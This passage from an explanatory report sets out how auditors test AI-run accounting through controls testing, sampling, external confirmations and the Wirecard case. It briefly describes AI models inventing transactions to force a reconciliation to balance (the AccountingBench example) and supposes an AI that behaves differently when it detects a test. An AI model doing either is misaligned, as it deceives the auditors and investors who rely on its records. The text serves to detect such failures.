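If the company withholds records, the auditor first looks for other evidence. If the pump maker refused to release the provenance record for the service accrual, the visit sheets would still support a figure of $1.95 million. The auditor would want to know why the company refused, but could probably still give an ordinary opinion.

The consequences are more serious if no other evidence exists. Suppose the client AI also estimated warranty costs at $40 million and the company won't reveal the data or assumptions. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* states that restrictions on the audit, or inadequate accounting records, may require a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A qualified opinion means the auditor considers the statements fair except for a particular matter, here the warranty estimate, while a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. Under IRBA's *ISA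 705 Revised*, the South African regulator's copy of the international standard, a lack of evidence leads to a disclaimer mainly when undetected misstatements could be both material and pervasive. That could apply if the company withheld the records behind most of its revenue.

If British auditors fail to obtain all the information and explanations they believe the audit needs, section 498 also requires them to say so in their report. Investors and lenders would then learn of the refusal, which gives management a strong reason to cooperate.

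### When a vendor runs the AI

Many companies don't run their own AI. The pump maker might rent accounting software from a vendor, which sends the contracts to another company's language model. COSO warns that buying AI from a vendor limits a company's view of the training data, model updates and underlying controls. The pump maker's auditor can see even less, because the audit firm may have no contract with either supplier. Section 499 probably applies to a vendor that stores the pump maker's ledger, since it holds the books. It is much less likely to apply to a model developer that processes a contract and keeps nothing.

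Auditors dealt with outsourced payroll and data centres long before AI. The vendor hires one auditor to examine its controls and gives the report to its customers, so that each customer's auditor doesn't have to inspect the vendor. In the US, this is a SOC 1 report, and the corresponding international standard is ISAE 3402. KPMG's *Beyond compliance high quality SOC audits* explains that SOC 1 covers controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, while SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor that offers only a SOC 2 report may have shown that its service is secure without addressing how its AI calculates accruals.

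SOC 1 reports come in two types. Type 1 describes the controls and assesses their design at one date, and type 2 also tests whether they worked over a period. Even a type 2 report can leave out much of what the pump maker's auditor needs to know:

| Gap | How it affects the pump maker |
|---|---|
| The model developer | The report may exclude the company that supplies the vendor's language model |
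| Recent changes | The report covers January to September, but the vendor changed models in November |
| The customer's own controls | The report assumes that the pump maker reviews each accrual, which it may not do |
| Individual entries | The report doesn't show whether the $2.1 million is right |

Mondaq's *What Is a SOC 1 Report and Why It Matters* advises readers to check whether the report includes the controls of the vendor's own suppliers or excludes them ("carves out"). RedOps Cyber Intelligence, a security company, notes that vendors' SOC 2 reports commonly carve out the provider of the underlying model and don't cover features launched after the reporting period. Both gaps can also occur in SOC 1 reports. For the months after the reporting period, vendors often supply a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

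The pump maker's auditor remains responsible for the opinion, however good the vendor's report is. Open Exam Prep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, adds that insufficient evidence about a vendor's controls may limit the scope of the audit in the same way as missing client records. The pump maker can avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to keep provenance records, announce model changes and give the auditor access. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and its auditor would then have to rely more on original documents and outside evidence.

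### Getting the data out safely

The audit AI should have read-only access, so it can copy records but can't post, correct or delete them. This protects the client's books from mistakes by the audit AI. It also keeps the audit firm from doing the client's bookkeeping, which would threaten its independence.

The auditor should extract the data directly from the ledger, document store and log system. If the client's AI or staff prepare the data, a filter could leave out a subsidiary or all entries under a certain amount, by accident or on purpose. Direct extraction reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because the auditor's connection may lack permission to see some records and return the rest without an error message.

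Completeness checks can reveal missing ledger entries and provenance records. For each account, the opening balance plus the year's entries should equal the closing balance, and the closing balances should agree with the financial statements. The audit AI can also check that every ledger entry by the client AI has a provenance record and that every record has an entry. If the ledger contains 412,000 entries by the client AI and 409,500 of them have a record, the auditor should ask about the other 2,500. The auditor should also look into records without a matching entry, since someone may have deleted the entry.

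Text supplied by the client can influence an audit AI that reads it, so the audit firm must treat all such text as untrusted.

Provenance records can be more sensitive than the ledger, because they may include whole emails, customers' personal details and draft contracts. Some may contain legal advice, and section 499 does not oblige anyone to disclose legally privileged material. The audit firm also has its own confidentiality duties. CalCPA, the association of Californian accountants, warns that uploading client data to an outside AI platform without the client's consent may breach the AICPA's code of conduct. Before connecting its audit AI, the firm should agree with the client which records it may copy, where it will process them, and whether its AI supplier may keep them. The auditor can read the most sensitive records on the client's own system and copy only what is needed for the audit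 file.

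## Testing the client's AI as part of its internal controls

A provenance record helps the auditor examine a single entry. When a client's AI makes hundreds of thousands of entries, the auditor may also want to know how reliable the system is as a whole. Accountants disagree about whether that requires someone to certify the AI.

### Certify the system, or test the information

*AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, published in Accounting Today in 2026, says that nobody has independently certified that the AI behind a client's work is reliable. An auditor's opinion carries weight because the auditor is independent of the company, has full access to its records and applies a standard that someone else set. The article argues that AI meets none of these conditions, because the developer decides what counts as reliable, trains the model to that definition, tests it and reports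 the results. It lists three failures that would count against a system: omitting important information, fabricating support, and instability (reaching different conclusions from the same facts).

The sequel, Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, compares an AI system to a bank. Auditors examine the controls over a bank's millions of transactions rather than checking each one. The article proposes that they similarly examine how a developer trained and evaluated its AI. Developers keep the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) secret, and the article says this restricts an audit enough to require a disclaimer of opinion. Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash* adds that a system should get a qualified opinion at best if nobody can corroborate its self-evaluation.

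A reply took the opposite view, that auditors test the information, however the company produced it. The PCAOB's evidence standard supports this. It requires auditors who use company information to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. Auditors don't have to certify the tool that produced the information, and they have never required certification for spreadsheets. If the auditor reads the pump contract and arrives at the same $96,000 and $24,000, the entry is right whether a clerk or a language model made it.

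The case for certification is strongest for the claims a developer makes about its own model. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors may use control tests by a company's staff or contractors only if they are competent and objective. By the same reasoning, a developer's scores for its own model are weak evidence.

But a certificate for the model would provide little evidence about the pump maker's revenue. The same model may read contracts well with one set of instructions and badly with another. KPMG notes that AI certifications from vendors generally don't address the points in a company's process where its accounts could go wrong. The bank comparison also supports the more modest conclusion that the pump maker's auditor can test the controls as the company operates them, as a bank's auditor does, without seeing the model's weights.

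### When checking the amounts is enough

The auditor of a small listed company with 400 sales a year can read every contract, ask the main customers to confirm what they owe, and count the stock. PCAOB's *AS 2301* allows auditors to assume that controls don't work and rely on substantive tests alone, so this auditor can give an opinion on the company's accounts without testing the client's AI.

The position changes if the pump maker rents out pumps and charges by the hour. Sensors report the running time, and the client AI turns the readings into five million charges a year. An audit AI can recalculate all five million, but it has to use readings that the company's own systems recorded. If those systems dropped a tenth of the readings, the recalculated charges would still match the ledger.

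Under AS 2301, when important information exists only in electronic form, substantive tests may not provide enough evidence by themselves, and the auditor must then test the controls over that information. The same can apply to estimates from complex models.

The law can also require tests of controls. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate reporting, requires auditors of larger listed companies to give an opinion on internal control as well as on the accounts. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the standard for that work, a company's controls are not effective if they have a material weakness, a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected.

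A material weakness can exist even when the accounts are right, so auditors giving an opinion on internal controls are not allowed to infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the amounts. Suppose the audit AI checks every pump contract and every entry is correct. The pump maker's own check might still be useless, and this would not show because there were no errors for it to catch that year.

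The auditor has to test only the controls that matter to the conclusion, not every AI the company uses. If an accountant at the pump maker reads all the large contracts and recalculates the revenue, that review might be precise enough to catch any material error, and the auditor could test the review instead of the AI. But if the accountant approves whatever the client AI proposes, the control depends on the AI.

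Far fewer companies may soon need an opinion on controls. The SEC wants to exempt companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $2 billion (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). About 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, but they account for only about 6.5% of total float (Mondaq, *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, opposes the proposal in its current form because it would make lighter rules the permanent default. A&O Shearman expects final rules on the SEC's significant pending proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026). Even if the exemption passes, auditors of exempt companies will have to test controls wherever testing the amounts alone isn't adequate.

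### Why ordinary software needs so few tests

Suppose the pump maker's payment software blocks any invoice for more units than the warehouse received. An auditor might test this with three invoices: one that matches the receipt, one that bills for too many castings, and one with no receipt. The program applies the same rule every time, so if it blocks a bill for 600 castings against a receipt for 580, it will block the next such bill too. A clerk who compares the documents by hand may be less careful on some days than others, so the auditor would have to check many more of the clerk's decisions.

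The PCAOB's AS 2201 lets auditors take this reasoning further through "benchmarking", which means testing an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may rely on the control without repeating the test, provided it has not changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes benchmarking as a three-year cycle with most of the work in the first year, but the standard sets no fixed period. According to the standard, an unchanged program can still stop working when its data change, for example if it was designed for positive amounts and negative ones begin to appear.

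The same reasoning doesn't apply to a language model. It may read one maintenance clause correctly and misread the next because the wording or layout is different, and nobody can list in advance all the differences that matter. Turning off the model's randomness would help it give the same answer on the same contract, but the auditor still wouldn't know how it would read a different one.

The auditor also has more difficulty confirming that nothing has changed in an AI system than in ordinary software. For ordinary software, the auditor can look up when developers last rebuilt the program. When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the model, its instructions and the documents it looks up can all change separately, and COSO warns that these changes can happen without visible notice. In one of COSO's cases, a vendor updated the text-recognition software behind a tool that extracted contract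 clauses, and the tool's performance got worse. The company restored the old version within 24 hours, but it monitored the tool quarterly, so the fault could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Benchmarking still suits the ordinary software around the model. It also suits a script that an AI wrote once and the company runs unchanged.

### A test, step by step

US regulators have not prescribed a test for AI controls. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules for Financial Reporting* quotes Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, who said in June 2026 that the pace of change would make definitive rules hard to write. COSO suggests using test populations to measure an AI's accuracy and to try it on unusual cases. The pump maker could run such a test as follows.

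The auditor first defines the control. The client AI reads each sales contract and lists what the company has promised. Ordinary software then holds back any entry that omits one of those promises, and contracts that the AI marks as doubtful go to a revenue accountant. The auditor follows one contract through the whole process, using the same documents and systems as the staff, to see whether the design could catch the errors that matter. When testing the control, the auditor should count missed promises and false alarms separately, because a missed promise can put revenue in the wrong year, while a false alarm mainly takes up the accountant's time.

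Next, the auditor identifies the version being tested by recording the model, its instructions and settings, the documents it can look up, and the confidence score below which a contract counts as doubtful. The test should run in a copy of the live system so that no test contract reaches the ledger.

The auditor then needs contracts with known answers. Two accountants could each list the promises in a contract without seeing the other's answer or the AI's, and a third could settle any disagreement. An AI should not write the answer key by itself, because it might share the client AI's errors.

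A random sample shows how the AI handles typical contracts but includes few unusual ones. In COSO's contract case, accuracy was high on clean files but fell sharply on scanned faxes. If 2% of the pump maker's contracts are scans, a random sample of 300 will contain about six. The auditor should therefore add a separate set of difficult contracts, such as scans, new templates, and contracts that call maintenance "annual inspection" or promise it in a later email.

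The auditor must also report results for the two sets separately, because difficult contracts are more common in the test than in live work. Suppose the AI errs on 0.2% of ordinary contracts and 20% of difficult ones, and 5% of live contracts are difficult. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.19%, and more than four fifths of the errors are in difficult contracts.

The AI should read each test contract several times, say five. If it finds the maintenance promise in only four of the five readings, it will miss the promise about 20% of the time in live work, where it reads each contract once. A single test run would probably not reveal this. But repeated runs don't enlarge the sample, so 300 contracts read five times still count as 300 contracts.

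The auditor should measure both the number of errors and the revenue they affect. The auditor should also check the AI's confidence scores. If the AI is usually confident when it misses a promise, sending the contracts it is unsure about to the accountant will catch few of the errors.

The auditor then checks the change records to see which months the test covers. For the opinion on controls, the control must work at the year end and have worked long enough beforehand for the auditor to judge it. If the auditor also wants to reduce substantive testing of the whole year's revenue, the control must have worked all year.

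After a significant change, the auditor has to test again. If the vendor replaced the model on 1 November, a test from September doesn't cover the last two months of the year. The pump maker should also run its own tests before it accepts an update, because under AS 2201 the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control.

### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose the client AI gets all 300 randomly chosen cases right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is:

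(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an AI gets 1% of entries wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen entries contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the AI would pass the test about one time in 20. By convention, an auditor who finds no errors in the sample can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. In a ledger of 1,000,000 entries, a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 errors.

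A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of cases. The table gives more exact figures.

| Random cases, all correct | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Possible errors in 1,000,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One error in the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6%.

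These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Whether 10,000 errors would matter depends on their size. If each overstated revenue by $40, the total would be $400,000, which is small for a company with revenue of $500 million. At $2,000 each, it would be $20 million. The 1% of entries that could be wrong might include the largest contracts, so the auditor should test those separately, and perhaps test every one.

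The calculation applies only to the entries the auditor sampled from. If the sales team introduces a new contract template in November, 300 correct answers on contracts signed before then don't show how well the AI reads the new template.

### Why the cases must be new and realistic

A client AI can do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. The pump maker's staff might have used last year's contracts as examples in the AI's instructions, or the AI might be able to search the ledger and find the correct entry for each one. The auditor should choose the test cases without telling the client and block the AI's access to the finished entries. Repeating a few old cases after an update helps to show what has changed, but the auditor should calculate the error rate only from new ones.

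The test should also resemble live work. A fictional two-page contract is much easier to read than a real one of 40 pages with three amendments. The company might give the AI a smaller budget during the busy monthly close than it had in the test. In the APEX-Accounting benchmark, a low spending limit sharply reduced one model's score. The PCAOB's evidence standard warns that people may perform a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. An AI that can tell test contracts from live ones might also perform differently when tested.

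The auditor can draw a random sample of contracts that the client's AI has already processed and have accountants work out the right answers for comparison. The AI processed these contracts under real conditions, and the client could not prepare for the test. But the sample may contain few difficult contracts, so the auditor still needs a separate set of them.

### When the reviewer is another AI

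Suppose the pump maker now replaces the revenue accountant with a second AI, which reviews every entry before posting. COSO accepts that AI can help check AI and lists comparing independent models as one possible method. Corporate Compliance Insights says larger audited companies are converging on a more cautious arrangement, in which a person signs off on anything that goes into external reports. It also warns that when a model generates a proposal, reviewing the output may not be enough, and the model itself often needs validation.

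AS 2201 requires the auditor to determine whether the "person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence. This wording does not fit an AI reviewer well. A sensible reading is that the company must define what the AI may approve and name a person responsible for the AI, and that the test results must show the AI's competence.

To measure the reviewing AI's competence, the auditor has to give it wrong entries and see how many it stops. Counting how many entries it handles correctly isn't enough, because if 98% of entries are right, a reviewer that approves everything will be correct 98% of the time.

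Testing with errors planted by accountants can overstate how well the reviewer works. If the two AIs share a model, the reviewer may stop most of the planted errors but miss many of the errors the first AI makes itself.

Real errors are therefore better test material than invented ones, but they take a lot of work to collect. If 2% of entries contain errors, accountants would have to check about 15,000 entries to find 300. Past corrections are easier to collect but include only the errors that someone noticed.

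Testing the two AIs together is usually more practical. The auditor draws a random sample of entries that both AIs have passed and has accountants check them against the contracts. If all 300 entries in a sample are right, the error rate after review is probably no higher than 1%. That rate includes any shared errors, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate how often the two AIs fail together.

### If the control fails the test

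A single error does not make a control ineffective, because PCAOB standards don't require controls to work perfectly. The auditor considers how likely the company is to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. If the pump maker's AI regularly overlooks maintenance promises, and nothing else would catch errors that could add up to $23 million, the company very probably has a material weakness. The auditor must then report that the company's internal control is not effective, even if the year's revenue is correct.

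The pump maker can avoid that outcome if it replaces the control early enough for the auditor to test the new one before year end. Another control, such as a keyword search of all contracts, might also make up for the weakness if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

For the accounts themselves, PCAOB rules require the auditor either to test other controls over the same revenue or to stop relying on controls and do more substantive work. The auditor might have to read most of the contracts that the company had hoped its AI would read.

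## Evidence from outside the client's systems

Reading the contracts helps the auditor only if the contracts are real. The misread maintenance clause was in a contract for a real sale. Auditors also have to find sales that never happened, and the client's own records may contain nothing to show that a sale was invented.

### A sale of €1.2 million that never happened

Suppose the pump maker's German subsidiary is about to miss its annual sales target. In mid-December its sales director enters a false order in the name of a real customer, a chemical company, for 400 pumps at €3,000 each, and marks it as dispatched. The client AI then drafts a contract from the standard template, creates a delivery note and an invoice for €1.2 million, payable in 60 days, and posts the sale to the ledger.

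An audit AI that has only these records will pass the sale. The entry balances, and 400 times €3,000 is €1.2 million. The invoice matches the contract and the delivery note, which is dated before the year end. The customer exists and has placed orders of this size before. The provenance record also accurately shows that the client AI read an order for 400 pumps and processed it correctly.

This is circular evidence, meaning records that support one another only because they come from the same source. The client AI copied the customer, quantity and price from one order into all four documents. Their agreement proves that the AI copied consistently, but it is no evidence that the chemical company ordered any pumps.

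Such a set of records can also arise without fraud. In the AccountingBench test, models invented transactions to make a reconciliation work. A client AI that also wrote supporting documents for them would produce much the same records.

Extra documents from the client AI add little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one sale in 1,000 of this type is fictitious. The client AI's four records would agree whether the sale was real or not, so after checking them the auditor should still put the chance of a fictitious sale at one in 1,000, and forty more documents from the same AI wouldn't change that. Now suppose an outside source supports every real sale and wrongly supports a fictitious one 5% of the time. One supporting reply cuts the chance to about one in 20,000. A second, from a source with no connection to the first, cuts it to about one in 400,000.

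Tests that look independent can have the same problem. An estimate of revenue that multiplies pumps shipped by their average price would include the 400 pumps on the false delivery note. The Australian standard-setter, AUASB (2026), published a staff paper suggesting that international guidance should tell auditors to take the data for such an estimate from a different source than the figures under test.

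### Four ways to expose it

| Evidence | What the auditor finds | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own record of payments | No money from the chemical company by the due date in February | Real customers also pay late |
| The customer's confirmation | The chemical company says it owes nothing | The reply may come from someone posing as the customer |
| The carrier's record | No consignment of 400 pumps | The customer may have collected the goods itself |
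| Physical inspection | 400 more pumps in the warehouse than the stock records show | Staff may say the pumps are sold and awaiting collection |

The stock count makes it hard for the director to hide the false sale. If the client AI took 400 pumps out of the stock records, the count will find 400 more than recorded. If it left them in, the sale has no recorded cost and shows a 100% profit margin, which should attract attention. To avoid both problems, someone has to move or hide 400 real pumps, which is much harder than editing a file.

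Each of these sources can fail, but for different reasons. A late payment doesn't explain why the carrier has no record of the shipment, and the customer collecting the pumps itself doesn't explain why they are still in the warehouse. The auditor also has to reach each source without the client's help. If the audit AI sends its confirmation request to an email address from the client's customer list, the sales director may have put that address there. The auditor should find the chemical company's accounts department through a public register or the auditor's own earlier correspondence.

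### How the rules rank evidence

Under both ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, and the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the company or when the auditor obtains it directly. Under both standards, information from inside the company is also more reliable when the company's controls over it work well, and original documents are more reliable than copies.

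Many documents are hard to classify as internal or external. A carrier might email a signed receipt to the pump maker, whose system stores it, extracts the data and later passes it to the auditor. The receipt is supposed to come from outside the company, but the client AI, or any person with access to that system, could have changed it or made it up.

In 2024 the PCAOB added a paragraph to AS 1105 for this situation. As PCAOB (2025) explains in a policy statement, auditors must understand where such information came from and how the company receives, maintains and processes it. They must then test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies' 2026 audits are the first under it. Audit firms found the paragraph hard to apply. In July 2025 their US trade body, CAQ (2025),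 told the PCAOB that private discussions with its staff were not enough and asked for published guidance or amendments. The PCAOB then issued the policy statement in September and staff examples in October.

For the fictitious sale, comparing the stored receipt with the carrier's own copy would expose a forgery, but testing the controls might miss it, because a system can securely store a forged receipt.

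### Wirecard

Evidence can falsely appear to come from outside the client's systems, as it did at Wirecard, a German payments company. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion of cash that a trustee supposedly held for the company in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents showing the accounts were false.

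That month the Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked the balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed and similar companies for two years.

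A bank confirmation is reliable only if the bank keeps an accurate record, the right department consults that record, and its answer reaches the auditor unaltered. At Wirecard, the failure occurred between the bank and the auditor. The bank's records would have shown that the money wasn't there, but the auditor accepted papers from a trustee who owed its role to Wirecard as if they were the bank's answer. The Philippine banks also suspected junior employees of having signed false certificates, so even a real bank employee's signature was no substitute for an answer from the bank's own records.

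An audit AI could have read all those documents and found that they agreed with the ledger. The remedy was to ask the banks through a channel that neither Wirecard nor the trustee controlled.

### AI-made forgeries

Wirecard's forgers worked without today's AI, which makes convincing documents easy enough to forge for small frauds. The best-documented cases involve expense receipts. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has replaced templates from specialist websites as the most common way to fake them.

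The figures come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, and Business2Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* sets out their limits. AI made 70.8% of the receipts that AppZen flagged as fake, up from none in March 2025. That percentage covers only the fakes AppZen caught, so it doesn't show how many expense claims are fraudulent. The 1,471 AI-made receipts came from 174 companies and claimed $148,143 in total, or about $850 per company. Half were for $32 or less. These sums are too small to change an auditor's opinion on a large company.

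A survey for another expense-software company, Emburse, found that 40% of US workers and 29% of British workers admitted to having made a fake receipt with AI. Business2Community gives a breakdown of 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. These figures add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of all the US respondents.

Forged supplier invoices can involve much larger amounts. *AI umí vytvořit falešnou fakturu s originálním logem*, from the Czech business site Podnikatel.cz, reports that Czech companies have already received forged invoices asking for payment or a change of bank account. Its sources are two security companies with products to sell, but they plausibly explain that ordinary file checks may rate a fake invoice as safe because it contains no malicious code. They advise calling the supplier on a known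 number before changing any bank details. The company is the victim in these cases, and its AI could record and pay a forged invoice as if it were genuine. Every internal record of the payment would then be accurate except for the claim that the company owed the money.

The greater worry for auditors is a client that forges evidence. Rakesh Shaunak, who heads the London-listed accounting firm MHA, says in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* that the firm has seen no widespread increase in clients supplying falsified data, though it does see finance teams using AI to draft explanations and technical papers. This is one firm's impression, and it leaves out any forgeries the firm failed to notice. The published figures also cover only receipts and invoices, not forged bank or customer confirmations, which could support a far larger misstatement.

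A document's appearance is now very weak evidence of where it came from. An audit AI might detect today's forgeries by their odd fonts or traces of editing but miss later ones. Asking the supposed issuer whether a document is real works equally well however convincing the forgery is.

### The international standards under revision

For years, international standards allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards, has removed the sentence that allowed this from its revised fraud standard. The revised standard applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet*, 2025), which for most companies means the 2027 accounts. Similar wording remained in guidance elsewhere. The Public Interest Oversight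 Board (PIOB, 2026), which oversees the IAASB, wanted that removed too, citing recent scandals in which auditors had failed to deal with falsified documents.

On 5 August 2026, the IAASB published draft revisions of ISA 500 and of its standards on responses to risk and analytical procedures (IAASB, 2026). AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the changes. Under the draft ISA 500, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. Auditors would have to evaluate the information's relevance and reliability, whereas the present standard requires them only to consider these. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of them matter for a particular test.

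Wirecard's bank documents lacked authenticity. But checking for authenticity would not expose the pump maker's false delivery note, which is authentic in the sense that the company's own system issued it. The note is inaccurate, and the auditor can discover this only by looking at something other than the note.

The draft would also clarify that information "produced by the entity" includes information that the company obtained from outside and then processed or built into its own systems. The carrier's receipt would therefore count as company information once the client AI had turned it into data, and the auditor would have to evaluate its accuracy and completeness as far as necessary. This is the right result, because the client AI can record a delivery of 580 castings as 600 when it extracts the data.

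The IAASB chose principles over specific rules on technology, arguing that rules would soon be out of date. An appendix to the draft ISA 500 gives guidance on using "technological tools", the new term for what the standards now call automated tools and techniques. It does not require anyone to use them. In the version that AUASB circulated in March, auditors may need to evaluate information more extensively if it is voluminous, complex or unstructured, or if they can't easily trace a tool's output back to its inputs. They may need to do less if the data came unaltered from an identified source.

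The drafts also would not require auditors to consider the authenticity of every document. The March version had dropped a sentence saying so, but the published draft has one again. Some such limit is sensible, because checking every invoice with its issuer would be extremely expensive, but it gives auditors a good deal of discretion over which documents to check.

A proposed change to ISA 330, the standard on how auditors respond to risk, could reduce the use of outside evidence. Auditors must currently run substantive tests on every material type of transaction and balance, however low the risk. The draft would remove that requirement and let auditors rely on tests of controls alone for some lower risks. The AUASB's staff warned that risk assessments can be wrong and controls can fail. If the controls are AI, an account might go a year without anyone comparing it with an outside record.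 Revenue would usually remain protected, because international standards require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue and treat it as significant.

The consultation closes on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB aims to finalize the standards in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, 2026). They would apply about 18 months after approval at the earliest, so a company whose financial year is the calendar year might first be audited under them for 2030.

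The standard on confirmations, ISA 505, is also under revision, and the IAASB expects a public consultation from February 2027 (*Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). The project team considered making confirmations compulsory for some balances, but in March it instead recommended requiring auditors to consider explicitly whether to confirm balances such as cash and customer debts when the risk is high. The team objected that compulsion could encourage box-ticking, that privacy laws may stop some banks and customers from replying, and that direct access to an outside party's records can be equally persuasive.

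American standard-setters have gone further on cash. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards* that a new standard for US private-company audits requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist. It takes effect on 15 December 2028, according to caalley, a website for Indian accountants. After Wirecard, the stricter rule seems right for large cash balances, because one reply from the right bank can settle whether the money exists.

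### What a direct connection settles

Auditors can now get much of this evidence electronically. With a direct bank connection, the client authorises the bank to release its data, and the audit firm's system collects balances and payments from the bank, so the client's AI never handles the file. With an authenticated confirmation service, an intermediary carries the request and the answer between the auditor and the person or department that replies. It also checks the identity of both. The auditor still has to check that the intermediary is secure and that the client can't interfere with it.

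Either method would have fixed the step that failed at Wirecard, provided that the information came from the bank's central records and not from a branch employee willing to help the client. Either method also makes wider checks practical. An audit AI can compare every payment in the bank's data with the ledger, and would soon detect that €1.2 million due in February had not arrived.

But bank records can confirm only that money moved. Suppose the director, expecting this check, has the subsidiary lend €1.2 million to a friendly company, which passes it to the chemical company to pay the invoice. The bank's record of the payment is genuine even though the sale is false. The auditor therefore has to check money leaving the subsidiary as well as money coming in. An audit AI with a full year of bank data is well suited to searching for a loan of about the same size shortly before the payment.

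That scheme needs an accomplice at the chemical company, who can also sign the confirmation. Authentication would then show that the reply came from the chemical company, even though the reply is false. The customer may also confirm the debt truthfully but leave out a side agreement that lets it return all the pumps in January. The best protection is to add a source that the accomplice doesn't control, such as the carrier or the warehouse count, since a second reply from the same customer doesn't count as a separate source.

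### What the company leaves out

A confirmation request usually starts from a balance in the client's ledger, so if the client's AI never recorded €400,000 of castings from the foundry, nobody will think to ask about that sum. The auditor can instead ask the company's major suppliers for a full statement of account, including those with a recorded balance of zero. The auditor can also check payments made after the year end. If bank records show that the company paid the foundry €400,000 in February for December deliveries, the debt belonged in the December accounts.

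Both methods have gaps. A supplier whom the company has kept out of its records won't be on the auditor's list, and a bill that isn't paid until summer won't appear in the bank data before the auditor signs. Data from one bank also won't show a loan from another.

### When the counterparty's AI replies

The chemical company may use an AI agent to answer its mail. The agent could receive the request from the pump maker's auditor, look up the balance in the company's ledger and reply within seconds. If an agent also sent the request, no person at either company or at the audit firm would have considered the debt.

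An honest and properly authenticated reply of this kind can still be circular. Suppose the sales director sent the false invoice to the chemical company, and the AI there recorded it on arrival without waiting for proof of delivery. The chemical company's ledger now shows a debt of €1.2 million, and its agent confirms this to the auditor. The confirmation comes from outside the pump maker, but it is not independent evidence because the figure originated in the pump maker's own system.

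The auditor can reduce this risk by changing how the request is worded. If the form states the balance and asks the customer to agree, a careless clerk may agree without checking, and perhaps a language model would too. International standards allow a form that leaves the amount blank, although fewer customers reply to it. A blank form doesn't help when the false invoice has already been recorded, because the agent would fill in €1.2 million from its ledger. The auditor should also ask for facts that the invoice couldn't have supplied: the date the pumps arrived, who signed for them, and the customer's own goods-received number.

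The lack of a reply is even weaker evidence. A "negative" confirmation asks the customer to reply only if it disagrees, so the auditor hears nothing whether the customer agrees or a mail filter discards the request. The IAASB's project team wants to allow such requests only alongside other substantive tests. As more companies let software sort and answer their mail, auditors will have less reason to treat silence as agreement.

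## How an auditor's AI tests a ledger, and how well it has done

No auditor can ask an outsider about every entry, so the audit AI checks most of the ledger against the client's own records. It relies mainly on six procedures:

| Procedure | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every entry | The full ledger and a list of rules | Entries that break a rule | A wrong entry that breaks no rule |
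| Matching | Orders, delivery records and invoices | Sets of documents that disagree | False documents that agree |
| Recalculation | Prices, quantities and contract terms | Differences from the recorded amounts | Correct arithmetic on a wrong price |
| Anomaly detection | The full ledger, with users, times and descriptions | Entries ranked by how unusual they are | A mistake so common that it looks normal |
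| Contract reading | Contracts and accounting criteria | Extracted terms and a risk score | An overlooked or misjudged clause |
| Independent range | Past outcomes and forecasts | A range of reasonable amounts | A range too wide to expose an error |

### Rules, matching and recalculation

The simplest tests apply fixed rules to every entry. A rule might flag any credit to revenue that has no customer number, or any entry that the same user prepared and approved. Such rules are much better than sampling at finding rare errors. If 200 of 1,000,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 6% chance of including any of them, while a rule that describes the error finds all 200. But it is hard to write that rule before anyone knows what the error is.

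The audit AI can also repeat the client's three-way match on the original documents. Firms usually set a tolerance so that rounding and small delivery differences don't produce thousands of exceptions. In the castings case, a 5% tolerance would hide the 20 missing castings, which are 3.3% of the order.

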